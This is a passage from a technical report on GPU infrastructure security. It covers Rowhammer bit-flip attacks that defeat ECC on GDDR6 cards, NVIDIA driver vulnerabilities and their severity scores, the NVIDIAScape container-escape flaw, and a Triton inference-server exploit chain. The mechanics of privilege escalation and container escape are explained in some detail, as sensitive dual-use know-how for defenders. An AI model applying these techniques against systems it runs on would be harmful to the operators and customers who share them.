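Each uncorrectable error stops every program on the card, including those of other customers, and the card stays unusable until someone resets it. The researchers take a recovery time of 0.3 hours from a study of GPU failures. An attacker who caused one error an hour could then keep the machine out of service 22.7% of the time, or about 5.5 hours a day. Jobs would also lose any progress they had not saved.

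After each uncorrectable error, the card retires the affected row of memory and replaces it with a spare at the next reset. Every bank has eight spares. The ninth error in a bank makes the card report itself as defective, which qualifies it for replacement under NVIDIA's policy. The researchers reached this point in less than 18 hours. A dishonest owner could use the attack to get a new card. An operator who did not recognise the attack might return working cards and expose the replacements to the same attacker.

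### Ten milliseconds after a detected error

The card stops everything after an uncorrectable error, but the researchers found that the stop comes about 10 milliseconds late. Until then, GPU kernels that are already running can use the damaged data, including an altered page-table entry.

The delay makes an attack possible but difficult. GPUBreach relies on the driver to place a second page table after the flip. After an uncorrectable error the driver accepts no new requests, so the attacker has to predict where the altered entry will point and get the second table there before the error. This is harder to predict because the hardware attempts a repair even when it has detected two flips, which often changes more bits. The 94 errors each altered between 2 and 13 bits, about 5 on average. But the extra changes always fall in the same places relative to the original flips, so an attacker who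 has seen an error once can predict the result.

Twenty-six of the 94 errors were suitable for the attack. With one of them, the researchers used the GPU to change host memory in under a millisecond and gave their own process root privileges. The GPU then crashed, but the process kept those privileges. The attack worked only with the IOMMU off, a setting the researchers describe as common on Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux.

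A silent error gives the attacker much more time. The researchers found one on the A6000, where ECC miscorrected three flipped bits by flipping a fourth. Nothing crashed, so they could continue with the full GPUBreach attack, including its route through the driver, and gained root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on.

Finding suitable flips took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes. The researchers had the machine to themselves, which made memory placement predictable. An attacker on a busy shared GPU would probably find it harder to guess where an altered entry points.

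News reports have both overstated and understated this result. The researchers tested ECC on only one of the four cards, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) says the attack gained root on all four with ECC on. The researchers also report gaining root on the host, which lets an attacker run any program there, but the security company Kaspersky, in an article also titled *GPUThor*, wrote that the researchers had not managed to run code of their choice.

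### NVIDIA's second notice

The researchers told NVIDIA about the attack on 29 April 2026 and later informed Google, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA asked them to keep it private until 25 August. NVIDIA published a new security notice on 21 August, according to The Next Web.

OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for research, summarised the notice for its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC on every GPU that supports it, but no longer treats ECC as sufficient, and a driver update alone does not solve the problem. NVIDIA wants operators to combine ECC with an IOMMU, check that the IOMMU is working, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how customers share GPUs. It recommends its data-centre products for systems that need more assurance.

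NVIDIA's notice has no CVE number, so the CVE-based scans that many organisations use to find machines needing attention will not flag this attack. Administrators have to know which of their GPUs use GDDR6 and check the settings themselves. They may not have long, because TechRadar reports that the researchers plan to release their code on 15 November 2026.

### What the remaining defences miss

ECC is still worth using despite its overhead. On the A6000, it increased the time needed for a takeover from about a minute to four days. In a cloud, an attacker may not keep the same card for that long. Many attempts would also crash the card, which is bad for its users but alerts the operator.

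The IOMMU blocks the quick route from an uncorrectable error to the host. According to OSG's summary, NVIDIA claims that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the demonstrated attack on the host. The silent error still led to root with the IOMMU on, so "limit" is the safer word. The IOMMU also does not protect data in the GPU's own memory, such as another customer's model.

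The researchers advise operators not to share GPUs between customers who do not trust each other. This protects customers from each other's attacks and crashes, but leaves more hardware idle. It does not protect the host from code running on the customer's own machine, and the researchers' takeover with ECC on was an attack of this kind. The Next Web points out that such code could come from a package downloaded by a training script or from an AI agent with permission to run programs.

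Restricting untrusted code addresses that danger more directly, because an attacker needs permission to launch CUDA programs to use GPUThor. But a cloud service that rents out GPUs has to run its customers' programs, so it cannot apply this restriction. Other operators can, if they know what their software downloads and runs.

Operators can also watch the error counters. The card counts every flip that ECC repairs, and hammering produces a great many, so a sudden rise is a good warning. The researchers name two weaknesses:

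- The counter of repaired errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then mostly stops rising. At the rate they measured on the A6000 with ECC off, up to 1,500 flips an hour, that could happen within a few hours. An operator who checks once a day might see a high number that no longer changes.
- The record of retired rows includes only uncorrectable errors. A silent error does not appear there, and the counter treats it as a successful repair.

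The counters also help an attacker, because an ordinary user can read the number of repaired errors. A GPU kernel also takes longer to finish when ECC repairs an error during its run. In the researchers' test, it took 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5. They used this delay to find weak cells even though ECC kept correcting the data.

A lasting fix has to come from hardware. Stronger error-correcting codes can correct several flips at once, but they need more memory and bandwidth than the present code. Counting the activations of every row would prevent the flips. The researchers expect both approaches to help, but nobody has measured how much overhead the counting would add on a GPU.

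### Newer memory

GPUThor produced no flips on any card the researchers tested outside the group of four. These included several newer Ada cards, such as the L4 server card with GDDR6, as well as a card with GDDR6X and one with HBM2. It also failed on two other Ampere GPUs, the A10 and a laptop version of the RTX 3080. OSG notes that its pool has included A10s in the past and that NVIDIA does not list them as confirmed vulnerable. According to The Next Web, NVIDIA also saw no flips on GDDR6X or HBM2e, a later version of HBM2.

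The researchers tested only 1 GB of memory on each of these cards, using patterns they had developed for the vulnerable ones. They suggest that these cards have different trackers or, in some cases, use refresh management. Different patterns might work on them, just as GPUThor's patterns worked where earlier ones had barely worked. There is even less evidence about GDDR7, the memory on the latest graphics cards. Tom's Hardware reported that earlier tests in 2026 had failed to compromise it, and GPUThor lists no GDDR7 cards among those tested.

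Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards also handle uncorrectable errors better. They can stop the affected program alone and take the damaged page out of use, so one customer's attack would not necessarily crash everyone else's work. The researchers argue that a triple flip could still go undetected on these GPUs, because they use the same class of error-correcting code. The Next Web relayed a report that the takeover "can still work" on an A100. This assumes a triple flip, which neither GPUHammer nor GPUThor produced in HBM.

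HBM3 and GDDR7 add error correction inside the memory chips. An attacker would see fewer flips, so weak cells would be harder to find. But researchers have already flipped several bits at once in DDR5 memory with similar protection. Correction inside the chip can also hide repaired flips from the operator, who would then lose the early warning that error counters give on older cards.

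## The driver as trusted code: NVIDIA's 2026 security bulletins

In GPUBreach, the attacker flipped bits to gain control of the GPU's memory, then used flaws in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the host. Such flaws are dangerous even without flipped bits, because every program that uses the GPU can send requests to the driver. NVIDIA's security bulletins list the flaws it has fixed. The bulletin of 18 May 2026 covered 15 flaws in the driver and the virtual GPU software, and the one of 30 September covered 114.

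### Who can reach the driver

On Linux, the CUDA libraries open special files that represent the GPU and send requests through them, for example to allocate memory or start a GPU kernel. The driver carries out the requests with the privileges of the operating-system kernel. The operating system checks whether a program may open the files, but it does not interpret the requests, so the driver has to check every size, address and identifier in them. If it misses a check, a program with no special rights may be able to make the driver overwrite the operating system's data.

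Containers on the same machine share the driver, and a container that runs a model on the GPU needs access to the GPU's device files. An attacker inside that container can therefore exploit a driver flaw without first defeating the container software. A flaw in a virtual machine's own driver mainly endangers that virtual machine. But with a virtual GPU, some requests go to the virtual GPU manager on the host, where a flaw can expose other customers.

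### How a memory error becomes control

Many driver flaws are memory errors. MITRE, which runs the CVE catalogue, lists the most severe one in the May bulletin, CVE-2026-24187, as a use-after-free in the Linux driver. In a use-after-free, a program keeps using memory it has already released.

Suppose the driver keeps a record for each buffer, and one request is still using a record when a second request deletes the buffer. The driver frees the record's memory, but the first request still has its address. The attacker then sends a third request that makes the driver store data the attacker chose there. When the first request continues, it treats this data as the old record. If the record contained an address to write to, the attacker has now chosen that address.

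An out-of-bounds write is simpler. Suppose a table has room for 16 entries and a program asks the driver to change entry 20. If the driver does not check the number, it writes past the end of the table, into memory that holds something else. GPUBreach used such an error. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-24193 (GCVE-0-2026-24193)* (2026) records another, which affected the driver on Windows and Linux.

Sometimes the driver checks a value, but a program can change it before the driver uses it. PCGamesN's *Your Nvidia drivers could be insecure, and you should update now* mentions one such time-of-check/time-of-use flaw among the Windows problems fixed in May. In such a flaw, the driver might read a size from memory that the program can still change, approve it, and read it again when copying the data. Another thread of the same program can substitute a larger size between the two reads. The flaw is hard to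 catch because a reviewer would see a check in the code and an ordinary test would pass.

The virtual GPU manager has had the same types of error. One of the May flaws, CVE-2026-24200, was a use-after-free in the manager, according to MITRE. A year earlier, the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) recorded a flaw that let a malicious virtual machine overflow one of the manager's buffers.

Two of the May flaws were in the Linux driver's code for unified virtual memory. According to TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack*, an attacker could use them to cause a denial of service without elevated permissions. The UAE Cyber Security Council rates the severity of both at 7.1 out of 10. On a shared machine, one tenant could probably use such a flaw to interrupt every tenant's work, because the same code handles memory for all of them.

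### What the severity scores assume

These scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which combines the damage a flaw can do with how easy it is to attack. Secualive's *NVIDIAのgpu display driverにおける認証の欠如に関する脆弱性* (2026) gives the ratings behind one May flaw, CVE-2026-24190, which allows improper access to GPU resources through the driver's kernel-mode part. The attacker needs local access and low privileges, the attack is not complex, and the victim does not have to do anything. The possible damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability is high in each case. Version 3.1 of the formula then gives:

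damage = 6.42 × (1 − 0.44³) ≈ 5.873
ease of attack = 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 ≈ 1.835
score = 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708, rounded up to 7.8

The factor 0.55 stands for local access. If an attacker could exploit the flaw over a network, the factor would be 0.85 and the score 8.8. The need for local access lowers the score by one point, which makes sense for a PC with one user. But a cloud service that runs its customers' GPU programs gives every customer local access, so the lower score is little reassurance to its operator.

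Organisations have rated the severity of the same flaws very differently. Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) rates all 15 of the May flaws as low, while NVIDIA rated most of the driver flaws as high. OSG (2026), whose members share computers for research, also gave a rating of high. It considered the Linux driver flaws more relevant to its members than the flaws NVIDIA had fixed in two programs for running AI models.

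### The two bulletins compared

Press reports of the May bulletin disagree slightly about the number of flaws. TechRadar counted 14. ASCII.jp's *NVIDIAのGPUドライバーに脆弱性 最新版へアップデートを* lists 13 CVEs for the display driver (NVIDIA's name for the GPU driver). Adding the two in the virtual GPU manager gives 15, which matches Cybersecurity Help's count.

The September figures for the driver come from Security NEXT's *NVIDIA製GPU関連ソフトに脆弱性* (2026). Those for the virtual GPU software come from HardverFokusz.hu's *Kritikus Nvidia-frissítés érkezett régebbi GPU-khoz* (2026), some of them by subtraction.

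| | 18 May 2026 | 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Display driver, all flaws | 13 | 98 |
| Display driver, high severity | 8 | 63 |
| Display driver, medium severity | 5 | 35 |
| Virtual GPU software, all flaws | 2 | 16 |
| Virtual GPU software, critical | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 15 | 114 |

The number of driver flaws grew 7.5-fold and the number in the virtual GPU software 8-fold. The share of driver flaws that NVIDIA rated as high severity hardly changed, at 62% in May and 64% in September. For comparison, Dell's *DSA-2025-241* (2025) lists seven driver CVEs that affected its client PCs, though NVIDIA's full list for that round may have been longer.

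Security NEXT reports that the September driver flaws are in the kernel-mode layer and the firmware, among other parts. They include out-of-bounds reads and writes, use-after-free errors and missing access controls. The critical flaw, CVE-2026-47574, is in the virtual GPU manager for Linux and scores 9.9. Under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that needs local access cannot score above 9.3, so NVIDIA seems to have rated this one reachable over a network.

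### Why the number rose

The fixes for old GPUs make it unlikely that the main explanation is more mistakes in NVIDIA's newer drivers. According to Gizchina's *NVIDIA Delivers Massive Security Patch for Older Graphics Cards* (2026), NVIDIA no longer releases regular gaming drivers for its Maxwell, Pascal and Volta GPUs, only security updates. The September update for them, version 582.78, appears to belong to the same driver branch as 582.53, which fixed the May flaws. A branch in this state gets few new features, so most of the flaws fixed there in September were probably already present in May. The number of old flaws remains uncertain because Gizchina wrongly attributes all 114 fixes to this Windows download, even though the critical flaw was in Linux software.

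More searching is a better explanation. In its public list of acknowledgements, NVIDIA had credited finders for 7 of the 15 May flaws by the end of August 2026. JunDong Xie of Ant Group was credited with three of them, almost a quarter of the flaws in the driver. When the total is this small, one researcher's work can change it noticeably.

The same list, which covers all of NVIDIA's products, also shows how many flaws one search can find. It credits Frédéric Perriot, from a security team at Apple, with 26 consecutive CVEs from 2021, and NVIDIA's Offensive Security Research team with 20 from 2022. A few systematic searches of that size would account for most of the September increase. Some of the September fixes may also be a response to GPUBreach, but that is a guess.

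Automated tools for finding flaws may also have contributed. In its list, NVIDIA credits Tencent's Atuin Automated Vulnerability Discovery Engine, alongside three researchers, for a single CVE from 2025. It also thanks an AI testing agent from the security company Wiz. These two entries show that automated tools are finding flaws in NVIDIA's products, but not that they found the September ones. According to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, Google's threat researchers think public data greatly undercounts the flaws AI has found, partly because many records have no standard way to note AI's role.

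A change in counting could also produce a jump, because NVIDIA assigns the CVE numbers for its own products. If the same mistake appears in ten places in the driver, NVIDIA can publish one entry or ten. It could also have started publishing minor flaws that it used to fix silently, but then the share of medium-severity flaws would probably have grown, and it fell slightly, from 38% to 36%. The figures do not rule out that NVIDIA split flaws into more entries, because doing so at the same rate for every severity would leave the shares unchanged.

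NVIDIA's increase is part of an industry-wide one. Google's researchers found that monthly disclosures more than doubled between the start of 2026 and August, when they reached 10,740. They attribute the growth in high-risk flaws partly to vendors that publish many at once, so one large bulletin is a poor measure of a trend. NVIDIA's large bulletin was not an isolated event, however. *Adobe and Nvidia Patch Dozens of Vulnerabilities* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the company published several advisories in August, some for critical flaws. GCVE counts 326 CVE records from NVIDIA for all its products over 180 days, roughly the first half of the year.

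Most likely, people looked harder and found flaws that had been there for some time. The names NVIDIA credits for the September flaws would help test this. If one team found many of them, that would suggest a systematic review, while many unrelated finders would suggest that interest in the driver has grown generally.

### How closely people examine the driver

Outside researchers pay much more attention to NVIDIA's driver than they did to the clearing of local memory before LeftoverLocals. Researchers at Seoul National University and the security company Binarly were among those who found the May flaws. NVIDIA's list also includes VU Amsterdam, Yonsei University, Cisco Talos, Google, Microsoft and Tencent, though not all of their entries concern the driver. NVIDIA also has its own teams that look for flaws.

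Outsiders can study part of the driver because NVIDIA publishes the source code of its Linux kernel modules. PAGE404 modified that code for its measurements, and GPUBreach searched it for missing checks. NVIDIA does not publish the source of the GPU's firmware or of the CUDA libraries that programs use to call the driver. Researchers have to examine those as machine code, which takes longer and makes mistakes easier to overlook.

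The virtual GPU manager seems to get less outside attention than the driver. NVIDIA lists no finder for the manager's May flaws or its 2025 buffer overflow. NVIDIA's employees may have found them, or the finders may have wanted to stay anonymous. Fewer outsiders can test this software, since it needs a licence and a supported server card. Yet it separates customers from each other in a cloud, and it contained the only critical flaw in the September bulletin.

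If independent researchers keep reporting the same flaws, there are probably few left to find. Each of the seven May flaws with credits was credited to only one person or team, and the September total was far higher. Both facts suggest that researchers were not close to finding all the flaws. The first is weak evidence, because seven is a very small sample and NVIDIA may credit only the first to report each flaw.

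CVE counts also leave out some of the research on GPUs. NVIDIA thanks dozens of people without giving a CVE number, including groups at Tsinghua University and the Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur, and its notice about GPUThor had no CVE number either. An organisation that uses CVE counts to measure scrutiny would see coding errors but could miss hardware weaknesses.

### Attacks and public exploit code

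There is little sign that anyone has exploited these flaws. According to GCVE, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation of the use-after-free in the Linux driver but judged that a successful attack would give total control. CIRCL's record of the out-of-bounds write has the same two ratings. When NVIDIA fixed an earlier set of flaws in autumn 2025, heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed* also reported no known attacks.

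This is less reassuring than it sounds. Google's researchers saw attackers use only 0.23% of all the flaws disclosed in 2026. If that rate applied to the September bulletin, the expected number of exploited flaws would be:

114 × 0.0023 ≈ 0.26

So even if attackers found NVIDIA's flaws as attractive as the average flaw, there would most likely be no known attack on any of them. Attackers have already shown interest in GPU drivers on phones. In October 2023, Arm and Qualcomm warned of signs of limited, targeted attacks on flaws in their mobile GPU drivers. A malicious app on a phone can try to use such a flaw to escape its restrictions, much as a program in a container can on a server.

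Published exploit code makes attacks easier. *Chaotic Eclipse Released A PoC For NVIDIA GreenSection Memory Corruption Zero-Day* (Paganini, 2026) reported on 7 September that someone using the name Chaotic Eclipse had released GreenSection, a proof-of-concept exploit for a memory-corruption flaw in NVIDIA software. A zero-day is a flaw that becomes public, or that attackers start to use, before its maker has a fix. NVIDIA's large bulletin came 23 days later, but the date does not prove that it fixed this flaw. An operator could confirm a fix by finding a notice that links GreenSection to a CVE number and a fixed version.

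NVIDIA's bulletins contain little detail about how the flaws work, as PCGamesN noted in May. That gives operators some time to install the update, but not much, because an attacker can compare the old driver with the new one to see what NVIDIA changed. The comparison is easier where the source code is public.

### Who needs the update

Updating the driver on a busy server usually means stopping every job on its GPUs, so operators have a reason to delay it. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, on NVIDIA's developer forum, one customer asked whether the update was mandatory when an attacker needed local access. The customer managed GPU servers for a financial company, on a network with no outside connection.

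The closed network keeps out attackers who would have to connect from outside, but it doesn't stop an employee with an account on the server or a harmful program that someone brings in with a model or software package. If several people or teams run code on those servers, the flaw matters almost as much as in a cloud. The operator can reasonably wait until the next planned shutdown to fix it if only a few trusted administrators use the servers and they run only software they have checked.

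Operators who rely on vulnerability scanners may also learn about flaws late. NVIDIA published its May bulletin on the 18th, but the CVE entry for the out-of-bounds write did not appear until the 26th, according to CIRCL's record. A scanner that depends on CVE entries would have missed that flaw for eight days after the fix was available.

The September fixes also cover the Tesla V100, a Volta data-centre GPU from 2017 that many universities bought for machine learning. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026), NVIDIA plans to provide security updates for these older generations through 2028. After that, anyone who still shares a V100 between users may be running a driver that no longer gets fixes for newly discovered flaws.

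## Escaping a GPU container: NVIDIAScape

A container that runs a model on a GPU needs access to the driver, so privileged software must first connect the container to it. On NVIDIA's GPUs, that software is usually the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, a set of open-source programs and libraries. In May 2025, two researchers at the cloud security company Wiz showed that a malicious container could use a flaw in the toolkit to take over the host. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the flaw, CVE-2025-23266, which NVIDIA rated 9.0 out of 10 for severity.

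### How a container gets its GPU

A container starts from an image, a package with a program, its libraries and some settings. Whoever builds the image decides what goes into it. The image's builder cannot know which GPU or driver the host will have, so the toolkit adds the matching device files and libraries when the container starts. Wiz traces the steps for Docker, a widely used program for running containers:

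1. Docker turns the user's request into a description of the container. The toolkit adds a hook to this description, which is an instruction to run an extra program at a certain point during start-up.
2. A lower-level program called runC creates the container and gives it its own separate view of the machine.
3. RunC calls the hook. A helper program from the toolkit then attaches the GPU's device files and libraries to the container. It runs on the host as root.
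4. RunC applies the remaining security restrictions and starts the program in the image.

The third step is the dangerous one because the helper has full rights on the host, some of the container's restrictions are not yet in force, and the files it handles may come from an attacker. An attack at this point succeeds before the image's own program starts, so limits on that program do not prevent it.

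### A helper that accepted the image's settings

Linux programs receive environment variables, named settings such as the user's language or the folders to search for files. An image can define its own variables for the program inside it. Some kinds of hook start with a clean set, but the kind NVIDIA used here inherits the image's variables unless the developers prevent it. The hook therefore ran with root rights on the host while using settings written by whoever built the image.

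Some of these environment variables affect which libraries a program loads when it starts. An attacker could use them to make the hook load a library from the image, and the library's code would then run as root on the host. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) NVIDIA Container Toolkit Environment Variable Handling Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2025) attributes the flaw to a lack of restrictions on environment variables before the hook starts.

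The attack needs no memory error or careful timing. Wiz built its malicious image with a three-line file and a small library. NVIDIA rated the attack's complexity as low, according to the CVE record from MITRE (2025). The CVSS score also reflects that the damage crosses from the container to the host. If the damage did not cross that boundary and the other ratings were unchanged, the formula would give 8.0.

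### What an attacker could reach from the host

Some managed AI services let customers upload their own container images and run them on shared GPU machines. A customer could have uploaded a malicious image, gained root access to the host, and read or changed the models and data of every other customer on that machine. Wiz describes this as the most serious case but does not report trying NVIDIAScape on a commercial service.

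Its researchers had already done so with an earlier flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2024-0132. *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage* (Ben-Sasson and Riancho, 2025) describes what they found at two companies.

Replicate runs models that customers package as containers. The researchers uploaded a malicious package and escaped to the host. On the host, they found the password to a central database that Replicate used to queue work for its models. An attacker with the password could read or interfere with other users' prompts and the models' answers, even for private models.

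At Paperspace, a service owned by DigitalOcean, the host held powerful Kubernetes credentials. The researchers used them to list more than 700 machines. The same credentials also gave access to customers' models, source code and secrets such as passwords.

In both cases, most of the potential damage came from credentials that the service had left on the host. Root access to one machine exposes the customers who share it, but these credentials also exposed customers on other machines. The researchers reported the problems to both companies and worked with them on fixes.

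### Who had to update

NVIDIAScape affects the toolkit up to version 1.17.7 and NVIDIA's GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit across a Kubernetes cluster, up to version 25.3.0. The fixed versions are 1.17.8 and 25.3.1, according to SC Media's *3-line exploit revealed for critical NVIDIA Container Toolkit flaw*. Wiz also lists version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator as affected, but this is probably a mistake, since its workaround instructions are for versions before 25.3.1. Users who could not update immediately could turn off the hook that caused the problem.

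The two researchers, Nir Ohfeld and Shir Tamari, demonstrated the flaw on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays for working attacks on widely used products. They won $30,000 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2025*, 2025). Wiz says NVIDIA received the report that day, but the Zero Day Initiative, which runs the contest, gives the date as 5 June. According to Wiz, NVIDIA released the fix with its *Security Bulletin* (2025) on 15 July.

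Wiz published the complete exploit two days later. MITRE's CVE record appeared the same day, so operators whose scanners relied on CVE entries got no warning before the exploit was public. On 18 July, CISA noted no exploitation, but the exploit had been public for only a day.

Wiz estimated that about 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable. According to SC Media, the company based the estimate on an analysis of more than 100,000 public cloud environments. The Hacker News left out the "could" and reported that the flaw "affects 37% of cloud environments".

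The 37% figure is a share of cloud environments, not of GPU servers that strangers could take over. A cloud environment presumably covers everything an organisation runs in a cloud account, so a single outdated machine might be enough to count it. The estimate also combines services that run customers' images with companies that run only images their own staff built, though only the services routinely give an attacker the chance to exploit the vulnerability. Wiz sells a product that finds vulnerable machines, so it has an interest in a high number, and the environments it can analyse may not be typical. The estimate is still a useful sign of how widely organisations use the toolkit.

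Wiz advises operators to start with machines that run images from public or untrusted sources. A machine's exposure to the internet makes little difference, because the attack arrives inside the image. An attacker could trick a developer into running a malicious image, or tamper with one in a collection the company already uses.

### Flaws before and since

CVE-2024-0132, the flaw used at Replicate and DigitalOcean, was a time-of-check/time-of-use error like the one in the driver. The toolkit's helper checked the paths of several libraries inside the image, then attached the libraries one at a time. Attaching one library could change where the path of a later one led, even though the helper had already approved that path. An attacker could craft an image that made the helper attach the host's entire file system to the container.

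The container could only read the host's files, not change them, but it could still tell Docker on the host to start a second container with full rights. The flaw also affected gVisor, a Google system that isolates containers more strictly, though Wiz found that the last step of the attack might need adjustments there.

NVIDIA's first fix was incomplete. Wiz says NVIDIA's security team noticed this, while Trend Micro says it found the gap when it studied the patch in October 2024. Yupeng (2025), in *CVE-2025-23359*, also reported a way around the fix on a public mailing list. If all three found the gap independently, it was probably not hard to spot in a close reading of the patch. The remaining flaw received its own CVE number, and Wiz withheld details of the original flaw until NVIDIA had fixed both.

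| Flaw | Made public | Cause | Severity | Last affected toolkit | Fixed toolkit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | September 2024 | A location changes after the check | 9.0 | 1.16.1 | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | February 2025 | Incomplete fix for the flaw above | 8.3 | 1.17.3 | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 (NVIDIAScape) | July 2025 | The helper accepts the image's settings | 9.0 | 1.17.7 | 1.17.8 |
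| CVE-2026-24260 | July 2026 | A value or file changes after the check | 8.5 | 1.19.0 | 1.19.1 |

The first three flaws all involve the toolkit's support for CUDA compatibility, which lets an image include newer CUDA libraries than the host's driver was built for. This is convenient for customers, but it requires a privileged program to handle files they control.

The Container Device Interface (CDI), a newer way to connect devices, avoids the code behind CVE-2024-0132, and Tenable's *CVE-2024-0132* confirms that the flaw does not affect systems that use CDI. In toolkit versions before 1.17.5, however, NVIDIAScape affected only systems that used CDI. An operator who had switched to CDI instead of updating would have avoided the first container escape but become vulnerable to the second.

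The toolkit has also had less serious flaws. GCVE's *CVE-2024-0134* (2024) records one from November 2024 that a crafted image could trigger. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23267* (2025) describes another, in a different hook, that could let an image tamper with data or interrupt service.

Researchers broke the toolkit again at Pwn2Own in May 2026, succeeding in two of three attempts (Trend Micro, *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). Valentina Palmiotti of IBM exploited a single flaw and won $50,000 (Childs, *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, 2026). The other successful team exploited a use-after-free error and won $25,000 (CyberInsider, *Microsoft Exchange zero day chain nets DEVCORE 200k at Pwn2Own*, 2026). Trend Micro was still withholding the details in June.

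On 1 July, NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24260, which also affects the GPU Operator up to version 26.3.1, according to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026). Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround, so operators have to update. The flaw is of a different type from the other team's. It could be Palmiotti's, but Childs does not say what type hers was. Researchers have been finding serious flaws in this fairly small piece of software for two years, and there is no sign yet that they have found them all.

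Other container software has similar flaws. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three in runC. In two of them, an attacker swaps a file for a link to somewhere else while runC is setting up the container. RunC starts containers with and without GPUs, so avoiding NVIDIA's toolkit would not remove this risk.

### A virtual machine around each customer

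Wiz recommends separating customers with at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine, in addition to containers. A virtual machine has its own operating-system kernel and, for GPU work, usually its own driver and toolkit. A customer who escapes from a container becomes root inside that virtual machine, where there are no other customers. To get out of the virtual machine, they need a second flaw, for example in the hypervisor, the host software that runs virtual machines.

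The extra barrier also helps against flaws in the shared Linux kernel. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* cites a count by the security company Depthfirst of 5,976 kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. Linux's developers assign CVE numbers very freely, so most of these are unlikely to be container escapes, but an attacker needs only one that works. An AI system from the company XBOW recently found a kernel flaw that could give root to a program with network-administration rights, which many privileged containers have.

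The protection a virtual machine gives depends on what the operator puts inside it. If several customers' containers share a virtual machine, an escape from one container still exposes the others. An attacker inside a virtual machine could also have used the credentials at Replicate and DigitalOcean just as well, if the companies had stored them there. A service therefore has to give each customer a separate virtual machine and keep credentials for other customers' data out of it.

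Hypervisors can fail too. According to Trend Micro, a researcher from STARLabs SG exploited VMware's ESXi hypervisor at the 2026 contest and ran code across the boundary between tenants. The prize was $200,000, four times what Palmiotti received for the toolkit. Prizes depend partly on how much the organisers want a product tested, but the larger prize suggests they expect a hypervisor to be much harder to break. An attacker who starts in a container would generally need both a container escape and a hypervisor flaw to cross that boundary.

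The largest drawback of giving each customer a virtual machine is probably idle hardware. Seven customers who each need a seventh of a GPU can share one GPU if they use containers, but they need seven if each has a virtual machine with a whole GPU. Virtual GPUs avoid most of this waste, but they need a licence and depend on the virtual GPU manager, which has also had serious flaws.

Virtual machines also have smaller drawbacks. Each one needs memory for its own operating system, and the host usually has to reserve all of the virtual machine's memory in advance, because the GPU may reach any part of it by DMA. The operator has more copies of the driver to update. Virtual machines also tend to start more slowly than containers, which matters for a service that loads a model only when a request arrives. Once the model is running, the slowdown should be small if the virtual machine has direct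 access to the GPU, because the GPU kernels then run on the hardware just as they would without a virtual machine.

Small virtual machines called microVMs use less memory and start faster than conventional ones, and the experts Cybernews cites recommend them for untrusted programs. A company that builds and checks all its images can reasonably run them in ordinary containers, but a service that accepts images from strangers has a much stronger reason to add a virtual machine as a second barrier.

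## Inference servers and copied code: Triton and ShadowMQ

To use NVIDIAScape, an attacker has to get a malicious image onto someone else's machine. Most users of an AI service can't do that and can only send requests to an inference server, the program that runs a model and answers over a network. In 2025 researchers reported flaws in several of these servers that an attacker could exploit just by sending messages.

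### What an inference server holds

An inference server groups different users' requests into batches and keeps one copy of the weights for all of them. As Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Here is a GIFT*, the server's CPU code mainly schedules this work and launches GPU kernels. Most of the users' data, including each conversation's KV cache, is on the GPU.

vLLM, a widely used open-source server, divides the KV cache into blocks and records which blocks belong to which request. This record works rather like a page table, but it is ordinary data in the server's memory and no hardware enforces it. If the record is wrong, the GPU will use the wrong person's data.

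A lot of code has access to that memory. Shi and colleagues count 146,000 lines in vLLM itself and 3.6 million with the software it depends on. vLLM's developers made about 7,500 changes in a year. Shi and colleagues also count 31 CVEs for vLLM and 7 for NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, but the Triton figure must be too low, because NVIDIA fixed nine in August 2025 alone.

### Triton: from an error message to control of the server

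Triton Inference Server (unrelated to Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels) can run models from many frameworks. It hands each model to a component called a backend. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes a chain of flaws in the Python backend, which several other backends also use.

The Python backend has a part written in C++ that receives requests and a separate process that runs the model. The two exchange data through a region of host memory that both can open by name. (This is different from the scratchpad on the GPU that NVIDIA calls shared memory.) The region was safe only as long as outsiders did not know its name and could not get Triton to open it for them. The attack has three steps:

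1. The attacker sends a very large request. The backend fails to make room for it and returns an error message that contains the region's full name.
2. The attacker registers that name with Triton. Clients may set up a memory region of their own, so that large inputs and outputs don't have to cross the network. Triton did not check whether a name belonged to a client's region or to its own internal one. The attacker could then send ordinary requests that read their input from the internal region or wrote their output to it.
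3. The attacker changes the control data in the region, which includes pointers and messages between the two processes. A false pointer can make the server read or write elsewhere in its memory, and a forged message can trigger further errors.

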